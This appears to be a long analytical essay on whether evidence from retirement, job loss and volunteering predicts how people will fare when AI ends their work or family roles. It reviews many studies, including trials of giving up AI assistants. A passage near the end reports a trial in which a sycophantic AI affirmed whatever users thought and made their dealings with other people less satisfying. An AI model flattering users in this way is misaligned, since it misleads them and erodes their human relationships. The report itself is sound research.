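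Larger schemes have provided public jobs for decades, but the evidence on them is harder to interpret. Citizens of the Gulf states could long expect a secure, well-paid government job with a light workload. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier than private ones, but higher pay and shorter days could explain this even if the role itself has no effect. Many young citizens also preferred to stay unemployed while they waited for a government post.

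Chan and colleagues also describe the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on conservation work during the Great Depression. Taking part lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%, though it did not improve their wages or employment in the short run. A randomised trial of Job Corps, a later programme for young people, had similar results. Both programmes served people starting out in life, and a 60-year-old who has lost a long career may not gain as much.

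### Grandchildren, groups and hobbies

Looking after grandchildren occasionally is the substitute role that most clearly involves being needed, since a parent can't leave for work until the grandparent arrives. Chan and colleagues report that occasional babysitting generally goes with better mental health, while raising grandchildren as the main carer goes with more stress, particularly for grandfathers. Grandparents who babysit tend to be fit enough for parents to trust them with a toddler, so some of their better mental health may predate the babysitting. People who lose a job unwillingly can take up this role only if they have grandchildren nearby whose parents want the help. The role can also end abruptly, as it did for English grandparents in the pandemic.

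Clubs and other groups mainly supply company, and sometimes status. In the Chinese data that Xu and colleagues analysed, people who had joined in at least one social activity in the past month had 0.76 times the odds of depression (interval 0.62 to 0.92), and retirement increased depression most clearly among people who hadn't joined in any. The activities ranged from mah-jong with friends to charity work, so the result can't show whether being needed by a group protects people more than being welcome in it. Depressed people also stop going out, which may explain part of the association.

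A Japanese study avoids that last problem by looking at whole neighbourhoods. *Community-Level Participation in Volunteer Groups and Individual Depressive Symptoms* followed 37,552 people aged 65 and over for three years. People were 13% less likely to develop depressive symptoms where participation in volunteer groups was ten percentage points higher, whether or not they belonged to a group themselves. Ten points is a large difference, because average participation was only 10.6%. The groups may also help neighbours who don't belong to them. However, the analysis adjusted for age, sex, population density, sunshine and rainfall but not for income, and richer areas may have both more volunteers and less depression.

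Hobbies restore regular activity and, for some people, a sense of direction. Chan and colleagues cite research that links hobbies, especially those involving exercise, to healthier ageing, and arts activities to better mental abilities. This could matter after retirement, because comparisons of countries with different retirement rules suggest that stopping work early harms memory and other mental abilities. However, better health also makes it easier to garden or dance, and regular activity had almost no separate association with mental health in the studies that Paul and colleagues pooled. Hobbies are the easiest substitute to take up after an unwanted loss of a role, because nobody has to offer them. They may be enough for a person who was glad to stop work. Someone who misses being relied on will probably need a role in which others depend on them, such as treasurer of a choir.

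### What the successful roles have in common

In the experiments that worked, researchers offered people the role. Every refugee offered the job by Hussam and colleagues took it, and the Hong Kong callers had done little volunteering before researchers recruited them. Bridge jobs and ordinary volunteering mostly go to healthier people, who find it easier to look for them. For people who lost a role unwillingly and are ill, poor or discouraged, being offered a suitable role may matter more than what kind of role it is.

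Recognition is the benefit that recurs most often. In Marienthal it rose more than any other latent benefit, and among the refugees it took the form of standing in the family. Jenkinson and colleagues found in two cohort studies that volunteering was associated with a better quality of life only among people who felt appreciated for it. Williams and colleagues quote a volunteer who complained in an interview, "Sometimes you get criticized for trying to help".

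A timetable seems to matter less than Jahoda thought. It improved least of the latent benefits in Marienthal. In the camps, Hussam and colleagues gave some workers a calendar of their working days in advance and told others their schedule week by week. The calendar made no difference to wellbeing. The close link that Paul and colleagues found between a timetable and mental health may therefore arise partly because people who feel well find it easier to keep to a routine. But both groups in the calendar experiment had a job to go to, so it tested only the effect of knowing the schedule in advance.

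The role also has to last. Among the refugees, wellbeing was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each extra day since a person had last worked. Some benefits remained six weeks after the job ended, but in Hong Kong most of the benefits had faded within six months of the end of the programme. Several cohort studies also found benefits from steady volunteering but not from volunteering on and off.

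The number of hours matters less. The Hong Kong callers gave about two hours a week, the refugees worked seven or eight, and the Baltimore volunteers gave 15. Among the studies Williams and colleagues review, some found benefits only above 100 hours a year and others only below that, which suggests that there is no single right amount. But too many hours can do harm. Volunteers who felt overwhelmed had lower wellbeing and a weaker sense of their own worth. In one trial, volunteers were less stressed than the control group after six months but more stressed after twelve.

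## Does the evidence from retirement apply to AI?

Retirees and former carers lost their roles in a world where most adults still had jobs and most families still needed help. Commentators often skip the question of whether their experience applies to people whom AI replaces. Hills, a former president of *The Washington Post*, gave the popular version of the argument that it does in *Fortune* in November 2026. He cites a scenario from Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the US central bank, in which AI takes over some people's jobs instead of helping them work. Hills writes that, with "a few words changed", this describes retirement. He argues that "the psychological mechanism is the same" whether a role ends through retirement, a layoff or automation. Even if everyone gets a share of the gains and nobody goes hungry, he expects an identity crisis for people who built their lives around their work.

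The inference from retirees to people whom AI replaces needs four premises:

1. Losing a role harms people, apart from any loss of money or health.
2. AI will end roles in much the same way as retirement and job loss do.
3. People will react as today's retirees and unemployed people do.
4. People who lose a role to AI will be able to find a substitute role.

Hills's warning depends only on the first three. The hopeful version of the analogy, in which people adapt to AI as well as most retirees adapt to retirement, also depends on a supply of substitute roles. Hills applies his warning only to people whose identity rests on their job, so both could be right about different people.

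### The comparison across groups

Chan and colleagues make a more careful argument, matching several groups who don't work, or don't need to, to possible futures. The unemployed show what may happen if AI takes only some people's jobs. Lottery winners resemble people in a very rich society that hands out large sums, and retirees show what a long life after work is like. Citizens of the Gulf states, many of whom have had well-paid government posts, stand in for people whose governments guarantee them a job. Financially dependent spouses resemble people who rely on the state, or on whoever owns the machines, for everything they need.

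Chan and colleagues think three factors explain why some of these groups do well and others badly. One is whether people chose to stop working and keep control of their lives afterwards. Another is whether they can get the latent benefits of work elsewhere. The last is their social setting, especially the norm that people should work and the safety net.

People can lose control over their lives long after they stop working. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that after divorces past the age of 50, women's standard of living fell by 45% on average and men's by 21%, because many of the women had given up paid work to raise children. In the Gulf, some governments cut subsidies after oil prices crashed in the 2010s and often restricted civic life when the public objected. Someone living on a payment from the profits of AI could be comfortable for twenty years and then have no say when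 the payer changes the terms. Retirees depend on others too, but they usually have a legal right to their pension.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, would be valuable but "highly insufficient". That is stronger than their evidence allows. They left out studies of basic income because most participants still worked or needed to, so their conclusion rests on groups who lost a job or never needed one.

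They acknowledge other limits. They searched for studies topic by topic and selected them by judgment rather than a fixed protocol. Most of the studies come from modern post-industrial societies, which may be unlike the societies AI produces. They did not cover people who save hard to retire young, or poorer countries where many adults have long lacked regular jobs. They expect their findings to hold best if change comes soon or reaches only part of the population.

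Choice, money and status also tend to occur together. A 62-year-old who retires on a full pension has chosen to stop working, has money, and has a status her neighbours respect. A 45-year-old whose employer dismisses her has none of these. Comparing the two can't show how much each factor contributes to wellbeing, so we need cases in which only one factor changes.

### The role or the money

Lottery winners come close to such a case, because they get money without losing a job. Most keep working, but the size of the prize matters. In the Swedish study that Chan and colleagues review, the average prize was just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars, or about $16,000 a year over 25 years. Many of the Swedish winners probably kept their jobs because they still needed the pay.

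American winners are more informative. In one study the average prize was $7.2 million, and those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, enough for most people never to work again. If 86% of them kept working, which is within the range that Chan and colleagues report, the rest must have won, on average,

(7.2 − 0.86 × 5.2) ÷ 0.14 ≈ $19.5 million

Money does draw people out of work, though for many it takes a large sum. Lottery winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or their job was psychologically rewarding. Over a lifetime, winners spend about 11% of their windfall on extra free time, mostly by working less rather than stopping.

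This shows that many people value something in a job besides the pay, but not that losing the job would harm them, because none of the winners was forced to leave.

Trials of unconditional cash are a better test, particularly when researchers compare the cash with a job that pays the same. In refugee camps in Bangladesh, a part-time job improved wellbeing much more than the same money on its own. The workers also reported less physical illness than people who received only the money, and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Hussam and colleagues describe the small effect of cash as consistent with earlier pooled analyses of cash trials and mental health.

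The gain in mental performance fits the evidence that stopping work early harms mental abilities, a finding that Chan and colleagues say later studies in the United States and Britain confirmed. A generous payment could replace lost income, but it would not obviously prevent this harm. But people can keep their minds busy without an employer, and none of these studies tested whether retirees who did so avoided the decline.

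Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results elsewhere. The job was part-time, sociable and clerical, and the workers were refugees in a conservative community with strict limits on where they could go. Only 11% of them had worked in the month before the experiment began, so it measured the benefit of gaining a role after a long time without one, rather than the harm of losing one. A 50-year-old with a marriage, a garden and a football team may lose less when her job ends than a refugee gains by getting one. In eastern Congo, Quattrochi and colleagues found that vouchers improved wellbeing without any work.

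The evidence from retirement counts against the idea that losing a role is generally harmful. Millions of people retire each year without becoming more depressed on average, and unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they retired, although they gained no new role. Some of the apparent harm from losing a role also comes from losing money. Chan and colleagues describe European studies in which unemployed people did not necessarily see less of their friends and family than workers did. When they stopped going to clubs and outings, it seemed to be mainly because they couldn't afford them.

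The premise is therefore true of some people but not as a general rule. Losing a role can hurt people even when their income continues, as it seems to have hurt Swedes who felt forced out at 69. Hills's narrower claim, that the harm falls on people who built their lives around their work, is plausible, but the Swedish and Chinese studies he cites don't establish that retirement caused the participants' depression.

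### How AI has ended roles so far

Up to late 2026, AI seems to have closed more roles to newcomers than it has taken from people who already held them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, using payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. An occupation is exposed if AI can help with, or do, a large share of its tasks.

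The 19% is a gap between two groups, not a fall. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11%, while in the less exposed occupations it grew by about 10%:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

In data up to July 2025, the gap had been 15%. It seems to have arisen mostly because employers hired fewer young people, with little increase in the number who left or lost their jobs. Employment fell where people use AI to automate tasks, but stayed flat or rose where they use it to support their own work.

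AI probably explains some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, and the data aren't enough to tell how much. The gap shrinks when researchers account for education, part of it began before most people used generative AI, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computing jobs and adjust for remote work and rising interest rates. It also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

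The pattern is similar across white-collar employment as a whole. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by two American research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would suggest. The researchers attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people, rather than to layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023. Employers can shrink by that much without dismissing anyone. A firm with 100 clerks that loses eight a year and doesn't replace them will have 76 after three years.

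High interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the missing jobs. The 1.5 million figure is the difference between the actual number of jobs and the number projected from the trend in earlier years, so it doesn't correspond to identifiable people. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment fell, so some of the people who would have filled the missing jobs are doing other work.

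Studies of retirement provide very little evidence about people who never gain a role, which is a different experience from losing one. A 23-year-old who trained as an accountant and never got a post has no working identity to give up, but she has lost the future she expected. She also lacks much of what protects retirees, such as savings, a pension, old colleagues and the knowledge that she has done her share. She does, however, have time to train for something else.

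The nearest evidence comes from young people who have been unemployed. Chan and colleagues report that scarring, a lasting loss of life satisfaction, may be particularly severe for people who are out of work when young. Young men who got work through the Civilian Conservation Corps lived about a year longer, which indirectly supports this finding. But those studies cover people who could expect to find jobs eventually, and nobody has followed a generation that employers stopped needing.

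The evidence for older workers is less clear. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, employment of older people in the same exposed occupations stayed fairly stable or grew. Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, used a national survey to see whether employed people aged 55 and over were still working a year later. Before ChatGPT, those in exposed occupations were less likely than others to stop working, probably because their jobs were easier and better paid. After its release, that advantage almost disappeared.

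The change is small in most occupations. In Sanzenbacher's model, a computer programmer of this age has an 11.1% chance of stopping work within a year, up from 8.7%. The chance rose from 9.9% to 12.1% for accountants and auditors, and from 13.5% to 13.7% for painters. Employment could still be stable, because employers may be hiring more experienced people while others leave. Cuts in government research spending could have exaggerated the rise in exits if they fell mainly on exposed jobs, and a boom in AI start-ups could have hidden part of it.

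After ChatGPT's release, each standard deviation of extra exposure raised these older workers' chance of stopping work by 0.50 percentage points. Their chance of becoming unemployed rose by 0.28 points, but their chance of describing themselves as retired rose by only 0.02. More may also have left the labour force altogether, but that estimate was not statistically significant. So many of them seem to have been looking for another job. Their position is closer to that of laid-off workers than to that of retirees, who do much better.

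Some people who lose their jobs to AI may eventually retire. Sanzenbacher cites earlier research in which people who lost a job involuntarily often retired early. Retiring at 63 could free them from the norm to work, as retirement did for unemployed people in Germany. At 55, they would find it harder to pass as retirees and to afford retirement.

AI may also take different jobs from the ones people are glad to leave. Average results for retirement look good partly because many retirees disliked their jobs. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compared how satisfying and meaningful people found 417 occupations with how easily machines could do them. With estimates of automation from 2013, the most automatable occupations were the least satisfying. With estimates from 2023, which take account of language models, the relationship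 weakened or reversed. Teachers, therapists and senior executives are among the workers now exposed.

If AI replaced people in satisfying occupations, predictions based on retirement would be too optimistic, because more of the people affected would be losing work they loved. But an occupation can be exposed to AI without its workers being replaced. AI may be able to do most of a therapist's tasks while her patients still want to see her, and she may have more time for them. Even then, Gans's model implies that AI could make her work less meaningful to her.

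Job loss caused by AI may also last longer. Chan and colleagues point out that people can usually return to similar work after an ordinary recession, whereas AI may permanently eliminate some occupations. Unemployment does more harm the longer it lasts, so studies of factory closures, after which most workers found other jobs, may understate the effect on a translator or bookkeeper whose occupation disappears.

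### Whether the norm to work will fade

People's reactions to losing work depend partly on whether those around them have jobs. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish uneven displacement, in which AI takes some people's jobs but most people stay employed, from general displacement, in which few people work. If displacement is uneven, the norm that people should work should persist, and those without jobs will feel they are failing to meet it. If displacement is general, the norm may fade, as it seems to weaken for unemployed Britons whose partners or neighbours are also out of work.

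All the evidence up to late 2026 shows uneven displacement, and even if most jobs eventually disappeared, an uneven period would probably come first. The philosophical paper *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) focuses on this middle period, when many people have lost their roles but much of the population still works. Scripter thinks philosophers have neglected it in favour of today's workplaces and distant utopias.

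In a survey for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), 70% of American workers said paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 81% said the same of their role in their family. Among all adults, 65% agreed that people would lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI made work less meaningful. These answers reflect workers' views of their jobs and the public's fears, which may be a poor guide to how people would feel after a few years without work.

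In the same survey, 60% of adults agreed that workers must adapt instead of expecting outside help. Where most people believe that, someone who fails to find a new role is likely to blame herself, even if AI has abolished her occupation. But 59% also agreed that the wealth AI generates should be widely shared, so the same public might support paying her while she has no job.

No rich country has been through the general displacement of its workers, so predictions about it rest on weak comparisons. The British researchers studied people at ordinary levels of unemployment, and we can only guess whether the effect would continue if half the adults in a region had no job. In Marienthal, many neighbours lost work together, and Jahoda saw people there become disheartened. But they were also very poor, so we can't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of hunger.

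Evidence from the Rohingya camps counts against the view that the norm of working will fade quickly. Few people in the experiment by Hussam and colleagues had been working beforehand, yet those without work were 14 percentage points more likely to be depressed than those with some. That difference could reflect lost income, or the difficulty of finding work while depressed. The experiment gives clearer evidence that the norm survived, because men who received money without a job ranked themselves lower within their families. They may still have thought they ought to work, even though they could see that hardly anyone did.

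Those men had grown up expecting to earn a living, and they had not chosen to stop. A generation raised among adults without jobs might think differently. Retirement also shows that a society can approve of millions of people not working, as long as everybody knows who qualifies. People accept that a 68-year-old doesn't work because of her age and because they think she has earned it. They would probably not accept this from a healthy 35-year-old who has never had a job, unless not working became so common that nobody questioned it.

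Averages are also unreliable because groups react differently. In many studies that Chan and colleagues review, losing work harmed men more than women. In one German study, living with a partner made unemployment worse for men and easier for women. Chan and colleagues suggest that men face more pressure to earn and have fewer accepted roles outside work. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that women's jobs are more exposed to AI on average. A forecast based on earlier unemployment could therefore exaggerate the harm, because men made up much of the group that suffered most. It could also understate the harm, because a woman who has been a lawyer for twenty years may identify with her job as much as any man does.

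The harm unemployment does to wellbeing also seems to depend on the country. One European study found that unemployment reduced wellbeing more in individualistic societies, so American results may not apply to more collectivist societies, and vice versa.

### Who will still need volunteers

Retirees find substitute roles in a society that has openings for them. Charities want drivers, schools want adults to help children read, and working parents want someone to mind the children. Most people under 65 are at work in the daytime, so retirees have little competition for these roles. AI could change both how many people are looking for such roles and how many are available.

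Suppose a town has 300 volunteer places and 250 retirees who want one. If 200 younger people lose their jobs and also start looking, 450 people will be competing for 300 places. If schools then use AI tutors to hear children read, and charities replace volunteer drivers with driverless cars, the number of places might fall to 150, enough for one person in three. Organisations would probably pick people who were fit, confident and experienced, and those who most needed a role would be left out.

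The number of places isn't fixed. A hundred people with nothing to do can found a choir, which creates new roles such as treasurer. People may also need only a little activity, since volunteers seem to benefit from as little as an hour a week. Irwin and Brown report a proposal from Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, to spend some of the gains from AI on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Those fields have unmet needs today, so the town's shortage of places would at first come from a lack of money and organisation. If AI learned to meet those needs too, the town would have to find roles in which people wanted a human even though AI could do the work.

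Philosophers disagree about whether substitutes for paid work would be good enough, even if there were plenty of them. Scripter describes John Danaher's optimistic view that people can find excellence, community, status and a way to contribute outside paid work, and that automation would free them to do this more because their jobs now take up their time. Scripter replies that people's sources of meaning grow out of their own histories. A translator of 50 may have spent thirty years building her friendships, her reputation and her way of reading around two languages. She may enjoy a gardening club, and gardening may even be a better way to spend a life, but it can't give her those things back.

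Most retirees fit Danaher's view better. Most of the Americans whom Wang followed kept about the same level of wellbeing, which would be surprising if losing a long career usually left a gap that nothing could fill. Scripter could answer that wellbeing scores don't measure meaning, and that a person may be content and still have lost something irreplaceable. His argument is stronger for people in mid-career. A retired translator can look back with satisfaction on a finished career, but one who loses her clients to software at 50 has had hers interrupted. Her friends will also still be at work during the day, whereas a retiree's friends are often free.

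O'Neill and colleagues offer retirees as a model of how to live without paid work. They write that people whose identity isn't tied to employment turn to community, care, learning, nature and civic roles. But the people at risk are those whose identity does depend on their jobs, and they can't learn how to live without a job just from knowing that others manage it.

Danaher and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have also considered the possibility that AI will remove the need for much of what people do outside work. The retirement studies provide no evidence about this, because every retiree in them lived among people who needed things that only another person could provide. The roles most likely to survive are those in which someone specifically wants a person, as a lonely neighbour may want a visit, but this is an assumption about what people will want from machines they have not yet lived with.

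### Predictions for four situations

The evidence from retirement applies best to people who resemble those in the studies, so its predictions depend on how someone ends up without a role. The evidence on people who choose to stop working is good for those over 60 and thin for anyone younger. Chan and colleagues left out, among others, 40-year-olds who stop work because they can afford to.

The Austrian reform suggests that being forced out of work can harm people even when they keep most of their income. Men who left work early lost little income overall but still died sooner, though some may have wanted to leave. Swedes who felt forced out early did not clearly suffer in their mood. These results concern different outcomes, but together they suggest that a secure income reduces the harm without reliably removing it.

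The evidence is strongest for people who lose both role and income, because much of it comes from workplace closures. There is hardly any direct evidence on young people who never enter work. The predictions in the table assume that displacement remains uneven and that people are still expected to work. The confidence levels apply to the direction of each effect, since its size is uncertain in every row.

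| Situation | Prediction | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen exit, with enough money | Little change on average, and relief for people leaving bad jobs | Pension-age comparisons of depression by Maddock and colleagues; lottery winners in Chan and colleagues | High over 60, low for younger people |
| Forced exit, with income replaced | Some harm, mostly to people who wanted to stay, with less distress than if they had also lost the income | Kuhn and colleagues on Austria; Hansson and colleagues on Sweden; Hussam and colleagues on jobs and cash | Moderate |
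| Forced exit, without income | More depression and a higher risk of death, worst in the first years and possibly lasting for decades | Browning and Heinesen on closures; American and European closures in Chan and colleagues | High |
| Never entering work | Lower life satisfaction and possibly lasting harm, more so if friends of the same age have jobs | Youth unemployment and the Civilian Conservation Corps in Chan and colleagues | Low |

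## AI assistants that take over help within families

Paid roles usually end on a particular day, when someone retires or an employer lets them go. AI can also end roles within families, and this may happen without anyone deciding it. Suppose Paul, who is 48, rings his 75-year-old mother, who lives alone, whenever he wants to cook something from his childhood. When he has trouble with his phone, he asks his 20-year-old daughter, who is away at university. Then he starts habitually asking an AI assistant both kinds of question, and it answers at once.

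| Person | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | An answer in seconds, at any hour, without owing anyone a favour | The rest of the conversation, and his mother's own version of the dish |
| His mother | Fewer interruptions | Calls from her son, and a regular sign that she knows something he needs |
| His daughter | Free time, and no more explaining the same setting four times | A reason to talk to her father in which she is the expert |

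Paul made the choice and gets most of the benefits. His mother and daughter had no say and may not know that anything has changed.

How much they lose depends on what the assistant has replaced. If Paul still rings his mother every Sunday, the assistant may have replaced only the task of reading out quantities of flour, which she may be glad to give up.

The assistant may also have removed one of Paul's reasons to call his mother. Suppose a call about a recipe lasted 20 minutes, and they spent three of them on the recipe. The assistant can replace those three minutes, but unless Paul finds another reason to call, he and his mother lose the other 17 minutes of conversation.

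Or it may have replaced her standing as someone to ask. She can lose this even if Paul still rings to check that she is all right, if he no longer wants to know anything from her. She can also keep it with very little contact, for example if the whole family consults her once a year about the Christmas pudding. Standing is the closest of these to being needed, and a survey that counts phone calls would not detect its loss.

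### Two weeks without an assistant

The best evidence that assistants reduce contact between people comes from a randomised trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, assigning 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used AI for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

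Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). If 20% of people would otherwise score above a cut-off for loneliness, a drop of that size would reduce the share to about 17%. The 14-day group also saw more people in person (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). They did not work less, and their mood and wider wellbeing did not clearly change.

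Judging by the participants' own accounts, most of the extra contact may have come from spending less time on a screen. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% a mixed or worse experience. Only about 8%, or roughly 20 people, mentioned turning to other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Others had sought out more company, or had more free time because they spent less of it on their devices. But the question was general, and some people who rang a relative for advice may not have thought to mention it.

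The effect is small and could be smaller than it looks. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or 14, and people who expect to become more sociable may report that they have. In the 14-day group, 86% finished the study, compared with 74% in the one-day group, although reweighting the data to account for dropouts gave similar estimates. The trial also excluded people who would not stop using AI for $40 a week, and they may be the most attached to their assistants.

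Two other results suggest that habits matter. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely when they stopped, while the time they usually spent on it each day made no difference. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely, although only 442 of the 625 people answered that survey. If Paul gave up his assistant for a fortnight, he might keep ringing his mother afterwards because he had got back into the habit.

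### Asking colleagues, friends and parents

Experiments on who people would ask for help point in the same direction, though it is less certain what people would really do. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 American office workers to imagine preparing a presentation due that day. Each read ten versions of the story. In some they had used an AI tool for part of the work, and in others they had managed alone. They then rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

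When the story included AI, the average rating fell by 0.24 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about seven in ten people moving down one step on one of the three questions. The fall was largest for brainstorming (0.41) and smaller for checking a draft (0.26). Ratings did not clearly fall for looking up information, which people were least inclined to bother a colleague about anyway, or for reassurance about their own judgement, for which they most wanted a person.

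Letting AI do the whole task had much the same effect as letting it assist. But help-seeking scores were 0.31 points lower when workers had used the tool privately than when they had used it in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see the AI conversation. Some workers said that sharing the conversation saved them from explaining the problem from the beginning, or proved that they had already tried to solve it.

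These colleagues were imagined, and the participants used AI several times a week and did not distrust it. Families also differ from offices. Asking a colleague can make a worker look incompetent, but Paul's mother already knows he can't make pastry. If people turn to assistants mainly to avoid the embarrassment of asking someone, assistants should replace less help from family than from colleagues.

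How the assistant responds also matters. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering AI that affirmed whatever they thought. Others talked to a neutral AI that laid out several points of view, or to one that challenged them. A control group used no AI.

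Users of the flattering AI still slightly preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the AI, but their preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people using the neutral AI. They were nearly as likely to feel understood by the AI as by friends and relatives. They were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, but spent just as much time with them.

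This seems to conflict with the finding that people saw more of each other without AI, but the two trials compared different things. Zhao and colleagues took assistants away from people who used them daily for everything. Ibrahim and colleagues mostly report differences between one kind of AI and another, so their results show the effect of flattery beyond the effect of using AI.

In another of their experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with an AI and then imagined taking it to someone close to them. Those who had talked to the flattering version were more likely to feel that they had already discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26), especially if they had a friend or relative in mind rather than a partner. A son may therefore not ask his mother for advice, even though he values it as much as ever. *Talking to machines* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes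 children who also turn to assistants built for everyday tasks for advice, support and connection.

In a study at Uppsala University in Sweden, 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds chose whether to ask a parent or ChatGPT for help with each of 21 questions. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the experiment, which Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues published in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. The child's mother or father waited by a phone in another room, and ChatGPT spoke through a tablet. Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the Moon, seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word, and seven were about other people, such as what it means if someone keeps looking at you and says nothing.

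The study scored each set from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always the AI). Converted into the average number of questions out of seven that children put to ChatGPT, the results are:

| Questions about | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Other people | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Children preferred the AI as much for questions about other people's feelings and motives as for questions of fact, although questions about feelings and motives often have no single right answer and a parent may know the people involved. Still, 82% said the AI could make mistakes. One child said that "the AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

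The preference may be weaker at home. The children had chatted with the AI for just five minutes beforehand, so unlike their parents, it was new to them. They also all came from one Swedish university city. Still, *Children's Trust in Technology* (Joan Ganz Cooney Center, 2026) summarises American research with thousands of children, which found that by the age of seven they often prefer devices to teachers, parents and friends for facts, news and even predictions.

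### The person who is no longer asked

Nearly all of these experiments measured only the person asking for help. Zhao and colleagues recorded how lonely the participants felt but did not survey the relatives they rang for recipes. Chow and colleagues used fictional coworkers. In Uppsala, the researchers muted the microphones between questions so that parents could not tell when their child had passed them over.

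Even parents whose children live at home may not know that AI has taken over some of the help they used to give. The News International's *French parents underestimate children's AI use, survey finds* (2026) describes a YouGov survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds used general AI tools such as ChatGPT every week, but only 26% of their parents realised it. A father who doesn't know may notice that his daughter asks him for help less often and put it down to her age. Unlike retirement, this loss has no date, so researchers can't easily compare people before and after it. They could instead ask randomly chosen adults to give up their AI assistants, and then survey those adults' mothers.

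The nearest evidence so far comes from research on people who give help. *Providing Social Support May Be More Beneficial Than Receiving It* (Brown, Nesse and colleagues, 2003) followed 423 older married couples in the Detroit area for five years. People who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours were less likely to die, and so were those who gave emotional support to their husband or wife. Receiving help was not linked to the risk of dying once the researchers accounted for giving it. They also adjusted for health, mental health, personality and the state of the marriage, among other things.

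*Giving to Others and the Association Between Stress and Mortality*, a later analysis by Poulin, Brown and colleagues (2013), looked at whether helping others protects people in hard times. Among people who had not helped anyone in the past year, stressful events were linked to a 30% higher risk of death. Among those who had, there was no such link. The confidence interval for the contrast between the two groups only just excludes no difference. The 846 people in this analysis came from the same Detroit survey as the 423 couples, so it can't count as independent confirmation.

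Both studies have the same main weakness as the research on volunteers, which is that healthier people find it easier to help. The Hong Kong telephone trial is better evidence that giving support helps the giver, but its callers took on a new, regular and organised role, unlike a parent who answers a son's questions now and then.

The practical help in the Detroit survey consisted of tasks such as lifts, errands, housework and childcare, none of which a chatbot can do. The results therefore apply more to a future with driverless cars and household robots than to Paul's recipes. Even if they reflect cause and effect, they would apply to his mother only if she lost much more than the recipe calls.

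AI can also give relatives new reasons to ask one another for advice. Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guides Whom?*, interviewed 38 adults in Bangladeshi Muslim families. Families often still consulted older people about religion and family matters, while younger people increasingly advised their elders on online risks, whether information was credible, and AI itself. Families also limited how much authority an AI could have. Similarly, Paul may stop asking his daughter how to change a setting and start asking her whether to trust the assistant's advice about his pension. This would give her a more important role, but his mother has no such prospect unless the family still values what she knows.

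### When outside help arrived before

Government-funded care for older people is an earlier case of families sharing their help with outsiders. In the 1980s, an American trial randomly assigned thousands of frail older people to receive either extra home care or only the usual services. According to Kemper (1988), in *The Evaluation of the National Long Term Care Demonstration*, the extra care mostly added to what families did, although many people had expected relatives to withdraw when governments began to pay for care. The extra care reduced unmet needs, and both the older people and their carers became more satisfied with life.

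Later reforms relieved families in ways that are easier to measure. *Lifting the Burden* (Løken, Lundberg and Riise, 2017) found that after Norway expanded home care in 1998, daughters of older people living without a partner took fewer long absences from work, especially if they had no siblings. Japan introduced public long-term care insurance in 2000. *Spillover Effect of Japanese Long-Term Care Insurance* (Fu, Noguchi and colleagues, 2017) found that it helped family carers take part in paid work, though a later reform had mostly the opposite effect.

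Comparisons across Europe suggest that families adapt by dividing the work with professionals. Brandt, Haberkern and Szydlik (2009), in *Intergenerational Help and Care in Europe*, found that where public services were more extensive, adult children were less likely to give their parents intensive personal care, such as washing and lifting, but more likely to help occasionally with paperwork and household jobs. Richer countries may have both more services and healthier parents, so the services may not explain the whole pattern, but the pattern is consistent with the American trial.

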